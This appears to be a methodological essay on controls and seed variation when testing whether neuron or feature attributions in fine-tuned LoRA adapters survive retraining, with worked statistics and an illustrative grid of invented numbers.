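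Researchers can also shuffle labels during fine-tuning. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes a reinforcement-learning run whose reward uses shuffled labels. Changes that also appear in such a run can't be due to learning the task.

### Another task's neurons and the adapter's own

Neurons selected for another task are a more demanding control than random ones, because they are also important for something. In the cognitive-impairment study, ablating the neurons selected for diagnosis left the models' judgements of the speaker's gender unchanged, while ablating those selected for gender strongly affected them. The second result is needed because the first could otherwise have meant that the gender judgements were hard to change.

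*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies this idea within a single input. It tests a Sudoku-solving model on boards where two cells each have only one possible digit. Setting one cell's neurons to their average activity lowered the correct digit's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, by 11.4. The other cell's logit rose by 0.66. Both figures come from the same run on the same board, so general damage can't explain the difference. A comparable test for the memorisation study would put two questions in one prompt and try to steer only one of the answers.

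The effect of the target adapter's own neurons gives a rough ceiling for what transferred neurons can achieve. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why this comparison matters. It used three benchmarks to look for features that make a model reason step by step. Features found on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, improved results on GSM8K's math problems and BBH's reasoning tasks, but not on GPQA itself. If researchers had tried only another task's features on GPQA, they might have concluded that the features didn't transfer, when not even GPQA's own features helped.

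With both a control and a ceiling, researchers can express transfer as a fraction:

transfer = (old neurons − matched random neurons) / (own neurons − matched random neurons)

Suppose the old neurons switch 60% of answers, the adapter's own neurons 70%, and matched random neurons 20%. The old neurons then retain 80% of the possible effect, because they exceed the random neurons by 40 points and the adapter's own neurons exceed them by 50. This fraction can be greater than 1, as it was in some of Haseeb and Tahir's transplants, and it means little when the adapter's own neurons switch only slightly more answers than random ones. Researchers should also select the adapter's own neurons on different prompts from the ones used for testing, or those neurons' measured effect will be too high.

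### Tuning on separate prompts

Selecting neurons, tuning the intervention strength and measuring the effect each need their own prompts. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, ranking its 144 attention heads on one set of prompts and removing the top five on another. Huang compared the effect with that of removing 1,000 random sets of heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets, and the p-value was 0.001. This is the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give under the usual formula, so presumably no random set matched the effect of the selected heads. The lowest possible value is 0.09 with ten draws and 0.25 with three.

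Even this control can't detect when an intervention changes the wrong thing. Attention heads write their outputs side by side, and a projection then mixes them. Juli Huang compared removing a head before the projection with a common but faulty removal method. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top-five heads didn't overlap. She also warns against using tasks that a model can barely do. GPT-2 small is so poor at arithmetic that removing a head can barely reduce its performance.

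Researchers should use the tuning prompts to find the best intervention strength separately for the selected neurons and the random controls, so that the comparison is fair. If the selected neurons work best at a strength of 3 and random neurons at 5, comparing both at 3 shows what this particular intervention adds, but not whether random neurons could do equally well at 5.

### Seven selection methods under one test

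Eswar and colleagues applied several of these controls to seven ways of ranking a model's weight rows: random order, average weight size, weights multiplied by input size (Wanda), average activation, relevance propagation, integrated gradients, and a consensus of the last two. In five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, they set the 30% of rows ranked least important to zero. If a method ranks rows correctly, the model should still perform fairly well. They also removed the 30% ranked most important, which should do much more harm.

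The table shows the results for the lowest-ranked rows in Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity is normally 10.6. The second column gives the correlation between rankings from 8 text samples and rankings from 128.

| Rows removed | Stability of the ranking | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 |
| Lowest by weight size | – | about 1,050,000 |
| Lowest by Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
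| Lowest by average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Lowest by relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Lowest by consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
| Random, in the same layers as relevance propagation | – | 459 |
| Random, in the same layers as integrated gradients | – | 1,301 |

The two most stable rankings did far worse than the three less stable ones. Wanda and average activation also gave nearly the same rankings on another body of text. Eswar and colleagues explain that these scores mostly reflect fixed properties of the weights or the overall level of activity, which barely depend on the text. Such scores would probably be very stable across retrained adapters too, since nearly all of their weights are the same.

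Relevance propagation compares less well with layer-matched random rows than the paper's summary suggests. It appears to be about 900 times better than random removal, but random rows from the same layers were safer to remove than the ones it chose. The same was true in Qwen3-8B, where perplexity was 649 after removing the random rows and 724 after removing the chosen ones. In this test, its advantage seems to come entirely from picking the right layers. Integrated gradients did much better than its own layer-matched control in both models, so it also identifies the right rows within a layer.

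Eswar and colleagues then tested whether the methods could find rows tied to refusal. They scored each row by how much it favours complying with harmful requests, subtracted its score on matched harmless requests, and removed the top rows from instruction-tuned models. As a control, they removed the same number of random rows from the same layers, using three random masks per category. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused.

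| Category | Rows removed | Relevance propagation | Random rows, mean | Random rows, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The selected rows clearly had an effect that the random rows didn't, but the differences between them overstate how much refusal the selected rows added. The unmodified model already refused 48.8% of the hate prompts, so the selected rows added about 33 percentage points. The comparison with random rows suggests 54 because removing random rows made the model refuse less often.

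The medical and legal controls are even harder to interpret. In the base version of this model, removing a random 10% of rows reduced accuracy on a word-prediction test to zero. A model in that state probably writes nonsense, which wouldn't count as refusal. Removing the selected rows did less general damage because the researchers penalised rows that matter for ordinary language, which they didn't do for the random masks. As with the random baseline in the memorisation study, the control may have failed because it broke the model. A fairer comparison would use random rows with equally low importance for ordinary language.

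The researchers tried 36 combinations of row count and penalty size and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the same prompts they report. With 500 prompts per rate, choosing the best combination could inflate the reported rate by about 4 percentage points if all the combinations were equally good, which is small compared with these differences. On a separate benchmark, the models edited for hate and crime refused 76% to 98% of harmful requests. They also refused 66% to 88% of harmless requests that look harmful, up from about 30%, so the edit is less specific than the low refusal rate on ordinary harmless prompts suggests.

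Average activation also failed this test, because removing its top rows reduced refusal on hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both increased refusal, and neither was consistently better across models. The two methods selected largely different rows, although the overlap was still 6 to 12 times what chance would give. Low overlap between two adapters' rows would therefore not show that an effect fails to transfer. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that their rows are sufficient to produce refusal, not that they are necessary.

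The result expected by chance depends on the pool of rows, as it did for overlap. The paper describes refusal as concentrated in the feed-forward blocks because 77.6% of the top rows by relevance propagation in Llama-3.1-8B come from the blocks' two expanding matrices. Random selection would give 67%, since those matrices contain two thirds of all the rows in the model.

### Stable features with no detectable effect

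*Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (Fujisawa and Kondo, listed at ICML 2026) compares Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning through a LoRA adapter. Fujisawa and Kondo used crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of two models at once, to find features specific to one of the models. These features recurred across seeds, but in 100 paired ablations, removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the task than a random control of matched magnitude.

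A test of this size can miss moderate effects. If the 100 pairs are problems that the model either solves or fails, and the two ablations give different results on 20 of them, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points. The test would then miss a true difference of 9 points about half the time. The result therefore shows that the features' recurrence across seeds is not evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule one out.

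Two further controls suggest why the features recur. When Fujisawa and Kondo gave both sides of the crosscoder identical activations from the base model, none of the 12 crosscoders produced any model-specific features. When the two sides received separate halves of the base model's data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the real comparison, with about the same stability across seeds. That control involved no fine-tuned model, so a systematic difference between two sets of data is enough to produce stable features.

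It is unclear from the abstract whether the seeds belong to the crosscoders or to the fine-tuning runs. The crosscoders seem more likely, since stability across seeds was also measured in the controls without a fine-tuned model. If so, the result shows that an analysis can be reproduced on the same pair of models, but not whether a retrained adapter would yield the same features.

Researchers often retrain an autoencoder at each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run and treat the movement of its features as a change in the model. The null-step study retrains the autoencoder in the same way on a frozen model, where any movement must come from the retraining. In one comparison at layer 18, retraining alone apparently reproduced over 90% of the movement seen during real fine-tuning. The seeds again vary only the autoencoder, and every fine-tuning run in the comparison has the same sequence of checkpoints.

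Stability is still some evidence of a real effect. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, stable autoencoder features contributed much more to a model's predictions than unstable ones. That comparison was between features found by one method, whereas the failures above come from methods that can score highly on something other than the behaviour. Causal results can also be stable when the features are not. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, found that features matched between autoencoder seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but that causal effects stayed similarly localised when the networks themselves were retrained.

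*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched feature pairs point in similar directions and how many have similar effects on the output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs with similar effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11. For retrained adapters, this would mean selecting neurons separately in each adapter, then reporting how much the two lists overlap and the effect of each.

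### What each pattern of results allows

The table applies to neurons selected in one adapter and tested in a retrained one.

| Result in the retrained adapter | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The old neurons work, matched random ones don't, and reversing the sign reverses the effect | The effect transfers and has a direction |
| The old neurons work, but random neurons matched for layer and size work equally well | The disturbance explains the effect, and nothing links it to these neurons |
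| Random neurons leave the model unable to give either answer | The control is too strong, and the researchers should repeat it at a lower strength |
| The old neurons work, but so do another task's neurons at the same size | The neurons may be general machinery, or the task may be easy to disturb |
| The old neurons work as well as the adapter's own, with little overlap | The effect transfers, and several sets of neurons can produce it |
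| Overlap is above chance for the whole model but not for the layers involved | The two runs have their top neurons at the same depths |
| Overlap is high even within layers, but neither list has more effect than controls | The association is stable, with no evidence that the neurons cause the behaviour |
| The old neurons fail and the adapter's own work, at comparable sizes | The attribution did not survive retraining |
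| The old neurons and the adapter's own both fail | This method can't steer the adapter, so the test says nothing about transfer |

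## How many retrained adapters does a stability claim need?

Researchers could run all these controls in one retrained adapter and still not know what would happen in the next. A thousand test prompts give a precise result for that adapter, but that is still only one retraining, which is all the memorisation study had for each task.

### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Suppose a fixed list of neurons switches 50% of answers on average across all possible retrained adapters, and the rate varies between adapters with a standard deviation σ of 8 percentage points. If researchers test k adapters on n prompts each, the error in their estimate of the average is roughly

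error² = σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)

where p is the success rate. With 1,000 prompts on one adapter, the error is about 8.2 points. A million prompts would only lower it to 8.0, because the first term doesn't depend on n. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over five adapters lowers it to 3.9.

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show that results from a single seed can mislead. They trained rank-8 adapters for a vision-language model to pick the one true statement out of three about a photograph. With seed 42, training on 2,348 examples instead of 2,000 lowered the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. But when they retrained at four training-set sizes with three new seeds, the average error rates were all between 3.97% and 4.07%. The apparent benefit of more data had come from the seed. The interval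 did not reflect this because it covered only the choice of test items. Fine-tuning itself still helped, since the best prompt without it had an error rate of 6.2%.

Seeds can matter much more than this. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found large differences between runs that varied only in seed, especially on small datasets. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points over five seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a range of 7.7 points over three LoRA runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, more than any change to the data or training recipe produced. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. But all three runs reasoned entirely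 in Greek, as intended. Researchers need to measure the variation for the specific property they make claims about, because one property of a fine-tuned model can vary a lot between seeds while another stays the same.

Checkpoints from one run don't count as extra runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the same run. Scoring neurons at 20 checkpoints would show how their scores change during training, but only for one adapter.

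A single run per condition can be enough when the effect appears in every case. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a LoRA study of AI tutors, reports a collapse in 100% of cases at every adapter rank it tried. Each rank was a separate training run with its own random starting values, so this is better evidence than a single run. The steering results for retrained adapters are well below 100%, at 54.8% to 77.1%.

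Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. They pretrained BERT 25 times so that others could study the procedure. Repeating pretraining this many times is rarely affordable for larger models. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, and its developers trained one copy of each model instead. Adapters take much less compute to retrain. One of Hoque and Hossain's longer runs took nearly 12 hours on two small GPUs.

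### How far apart are two reruns?

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one that studied safety neurons) measured how the internals of fine-tuned models vary from run to run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, using 900 examples and a rank-16 LoRA adapter, and repeated the run with four seeds.

For each model, Chen and colleagues built a graph of features that are active together. Sparse autoencoders trained only on the base model convert the hidden states at layers 14 and 22 into features, with 50 active at each layer. At the last token of each of 500 passages of ordinary text, they paired every active feature at layer 14 with every active feature at layer 22 and scored each pair by multiplying the two activities. They kept the 2,000 highest scores per passage, averaged each pair's scores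 over the 500 passages, and used the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages as the graph's edges.

The distance between two graphs is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their edges. Reruns with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, and the base model was 0.057 to 0.061 from the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 edges, while two models trained on the same data differed by nearly 200. A researcher who compared the base with a single fine-tuned model might attribute all 300 changes to what the model had learned.

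The rerun band is the range of distances between reruns. Chen and colleagues count a fine-tuned model as outside the band if it is further from the base model than any two reruns are from each other. They applied this test to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers; DPO, a preference method that trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer; and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that they used to reward correct function calls.

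| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Models outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen, preference, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, preference, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen, preference, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
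| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

One of the five supervised Qwen models is an earlier one that isn't part of the band. Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the graph more than a new seed does. This held when Chen and colleagues replaced the autoencoders with random directions, so the result doesn't depend on the particular features. Preference training is at the edge of its band, and reinforcement learning is inside it.

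Training can change a model even when the result falls inside the band. The reinforcement-learning runs raised accuracy on function calls from 53% to about 89%, but there is no clear sign of this in the graphs. This may be because the graphs come from ordinary text, while accuracy was measured on function-calling prompts. The band is also wider than it would be if only the seeds differed, because the runs had different lengths and one used a different reward.

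A band from four runs is rough. In a later set of 20 supervised runs, the band widened to 0.030–0.039, though all 20 models were outside it. Researchers also can't reuse a band from another kind of training. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, more than the LoRA models' distance from the base.

### Comparing with the base, on the same hardware

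Every rerun starts from the same base model, so rerunning the training can't show whether a property existed before training. Chen and colleagues therefore also use a matched-base control, in which they measure the same quantity in the base model with the same autoencoders and text, and attribute only the difference to training.

The top 1% of active features at layer 22 receive 42.9% of the total edge weight in the model trained by reinforcement learning and 42.7% in the base model. Shuffling the weights among the trained model's edges gives about 33%, so the concentration is far above chance. Without the base model for comparison, a study could easily have called it an effect of reinforcement learning. For neurons, the equivalent control is to compute the scores with the adapter switched off.

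The type of GPU also affected the results. Chen and colleagues found that 0, 2 and 4 of the four preference-trained models were outside the band after 12, 29 and 60 steps, and concluded that the effect grew with training. They later realized that they had built the base graph on one type of GPU and the other graphs on different types. Rebuilding a graph from the same weights, code and text on another type of GPU moved it by 0.030 to 0.037, about as much as changing the seed. When they built every graph on the same type, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the conclusion.

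Their likely explanation is that tiny numerical differences reorder the edges near the 10,000 cut-off. If so, much of the band may come from these edges, which almost any disturbance would move in or out of the top 10,000, rather than from real differences in what the runs learned. A list of the top 5% of neurons has a similar cut-off, so researchers should score all their adapters on the same type of GPU. If training needs different hardware, they can balance it across conditions, as in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), where each of two methods had one run on four GPUs and two runs on two GPUs.

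### Did the changed edges matter?

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the changes in the supervised graph affected the model's output. They took the layer-14 features whose edges appeared only in the fine-tuned model's graph, replaced their contributions with values from another prompt, and measured how far the next-token predictions moved on 4,816 new passages. In the 10,000-edge graph, replacing these features had on average 12 times the effect on the fine-tuned model that replacing random features with similar firing rates did, or 3.5 times by the median.

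If fine-tuning had created a new mechanism, these features should also matter more in the fine-tuned model than in the base. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured them in both models, along with features that appeared only in the base graph. Relative to the base-only features, the new features mattered slightly less in the fine-tuned model than in the base. The result was the same for a graph of 5,000 edges. For 2,000 edges, the comparison failed a check because the base-only features had less effect than random ones. Chen and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning reproducibly changes which features are active together.

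### What k runs can establish

The distances of the five supervised Qwen models from the base exceed the average distance between reruns by 15.8 to 19.0 standard deviations, which sounds overwhelming. But the standard deviation comes from six distances between only four runs, and these distances aren't independent because each run appears in three of them. Chen and colleagues show that if all k runs are outside the band, the p-value can't be guaranteed to be lower than

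p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

however large the gap is. The proof needs only one assumption, called exchangeability. It says that if training changes the graph no more than reseeding does, the base behaves like one more run, so any of the k + 1 models was equally likely to end up in its position.

A model is the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. At most one of the k + 1 models can be the odd one out, because if A and C both were, each would have to be further than the other from a third model G. All k + 1 models are equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that the base is the odd one out is at most 1/(k + 1).

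The lowest possible p-value is 1/3 with two runs and 1/5 with four. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs, all outside the band. The later set of 20 runs reached 1/21. Comparing more pairs of runs doesn't lower the limit, because the pairs reuse the same few models.

Comparing two kinds of training with each other takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four supervised models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base, and the four preference-trained models were 0.032 to 0.036 from it. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put the four largest distances in one group. If the kind of training made no difference, the probability of such a split would be 2/70, or 1/35. With three runs of each kind, as in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, the lowest possible probability is 1/10. The learning rates of the supervised and preference-trained models also differed by a factor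 of ten, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences.

Similarly, the number of random draws limits how low the p-value of a random control can be. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) gives the p-value as (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b of m random draws beat the real result. But even a very low p-value from 1,000 random sets of neurons in one adapter is not evidence that the result holds for other adapters.

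The exchangeability assumption isn't strictly true, because every run starts from the base. Suppose each run replaces 100 edges at random, with no overlap between runs. Each model is then 100 edges from the base, but two models are 200 apart, so the base is closer to the runs than they are to each other. If every run also makes the same 100 further changes, each model is 200 edges from the base and two models are still 200 apart. The comparison with the base would then be level with the band, even though half of each run's changes are reproducible. This is a good reason to treat a result inside the band as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

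### A grid for neurons

The study concerns graphs of autoencoder features on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues didn't select neurons linked to a behaviour or steer anything, so the distances they measured don't show how much a list of memorisation neurons would change with a new seed. But researchers can apply the same approach to neurons by measuring how much results vary between reruns and judging a claim of stability against that variation.

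One way to do this is a select-by-apply grid, in which researchers train several adapters for each of two tasks, select a list of neurons in each adapter, and shift the neurons on each list in every adapter. Each row is a list and each column is an adapter. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses a similar arrangement for autoencoders, matching features from each of five seeds to the other four. Ying and colleagues ran this kind of cross-run test by pairing adapters with another seed's readout, and the loss was within the normal variation between seeds.

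The reruns need to vary everything that the attributions are claimed to be stable against. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared five runs that varied only the starting weights, five that varied only the data order, and five that varied both. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, so varying either one alone produced most of the spread seen when both varied. Those runs were pretraining runs, and neuron lists in adapters may behave differently, so it is safer to vary both. Setting a seed does not always control both. In Chen and colleagues' earliest supervised run, the seed fixed the data order but not the adapter's starting values. For the later runs, they set the seed before creating the adapter.

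Each cell should contain the success rate with the selected neurons minus the success rate with matched random neurons in the same adapter. Researchers should draw the random neurons several times for each cell, because reusing one unusual draw would distort a whole column. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, for example, one random draw gave 36% when the other eight averaged 8%.

The numbers in this example are invented. A1 to A3 are adapters for addition, and B1 to B3 are for inference. The last row contains neurons selected in the base model using the same prompts, with the adapters' answers as labels.

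| Neurons selected in | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 52 | 41 | 44 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| A2 | 40 | 55 | 38 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| A3 | 43 | 39 | 50 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| B1 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 48 | 20 | 9 |
| B2 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 51 | 12 |
| B3 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 46 |
| Base model | 36 | 38 | 35 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The same-run cells, on the diagonal, measure how well neurons work in the adapter they came from. They average 52 points above random for addition and 48 for inference. Most single-adapter studies report only this kind of result, which would make the two tasks look alike.

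The cross-run cells use neurons from another adapter for the same task. Addition neurons have an average effect of 41 points in these cells, or 78% of the same-run effect, so most of the effect remains with a new seed. Inference neurons average only 14 points, or 28%. Moving neurons from B1 gives an effect of 20 points in B2 but 9 in B3, so a team that trained B1 and only one of the other two could have found either result.

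The cross-task cells show whether the effect is specific to the task. Addition neurons add about 5 points in the inference adapters, so their effect is specific to addition as well as stable. Inference neurons add 12 points in the addition adapters, almost as much as in retrained inference adapters. The small effect that remains after retraining could therefore be a general effect on the model, unrelated to inference.

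The base-model row is the matched-base control. Neurons selected without any adapter produce a 36-point gain on addition, close to the 41-point gain from neurons selected with another adapter. This suggests that most of the stable effect on addition comes from neurons that already distinguished the two groups of prompts before fine-tuning. A grid without this row would show that the effect is stable but not where it comes from.

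Prompt noise can also make the cross-run cells look worse than the diagonal. Researchers should therefore repeat the selection in each adapter on new prompts to see how much of the difference between adapters is noise.

### Counting adapters, not cells

The grid's 36 cells for the adapters' own lists come from only six training runs. If A2 happens to be easy to steer, every cell in its column rises, so treating the cells as independent would make the results look far too certain.

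Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap repeatedly resamples both the runs and the test items with replacement, recalculating the average each time. The spread of these averages reflects both sources of uncertainty. For the grid, researchers would resample whole adapters, keeping each adapter's row and column together. With three adapters per task, each task has only ten distinct resamples, so the intervals would be crude.

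A simpler test is to count how often the selected neurons beat matched random ones. If the selected neurons were no better than random in a typical adapter, they would beat the random ones in each new adapter with a probability of at most 1/2, and in all five of five new adapters with a probability of at most 1/32. This test uses only one list of neurons, so it supports a claim about that list. A claim about the selection method also requires new lists. For example, researchers could train ten adapters, split them into five separate pairs, and test the neurons selected in one adapter of each pair on the other.

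| Claim | Fewest adapters for p ≤ 0.05 | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| This list beats random neurons in retrained adapters | 1 original, 5 retrained | 1/32 |
| Lists selected this way beat random neurons in retrained adapters | 10, in five pairs | 1/32 |
| Neurons transfer better within a task than between tasks | 4 per task | 1/35 |
| Fine-tuning changes the model more than reseeding does | 19 | 1/20 |

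To compare tasks, the researchers would divide each cell by the same-run effect in its column, because a task that is easier to steer could otherwise distort the comparison. They would then check whether grouping the eight adapters by their actual tasks gives a larger gap than the other 34 possible groupings.

These are minimum numbers, and they are enough only if the list succeeds in every run. Four wins out of five gives a p-value of 0.19. With eight retrained adapters, the list could fail in one and the p-value would still be 0.035.

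Researchers can get lower p-values from fewer runs if they assume more. Suppose a list of neurons beats random neurons by 40, 35, 44 and 37 points in four retrained adapters. Counting wins gives a p-value of 1/16, while a t-test gives about 0.0003. The t-test assumes that the effects are normally distributed, which four values can't confirm. Still, most readers would rightly find four such similar results convincing. A single retrained adapter doesn't allow either calculation.

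Four adapters still give a poor estimate of how much the effect varies. Even if the effects are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. Researchers will need more runs than the table suggests if they want to predict how a list will do in the next adapter, and not just show that it works on average.
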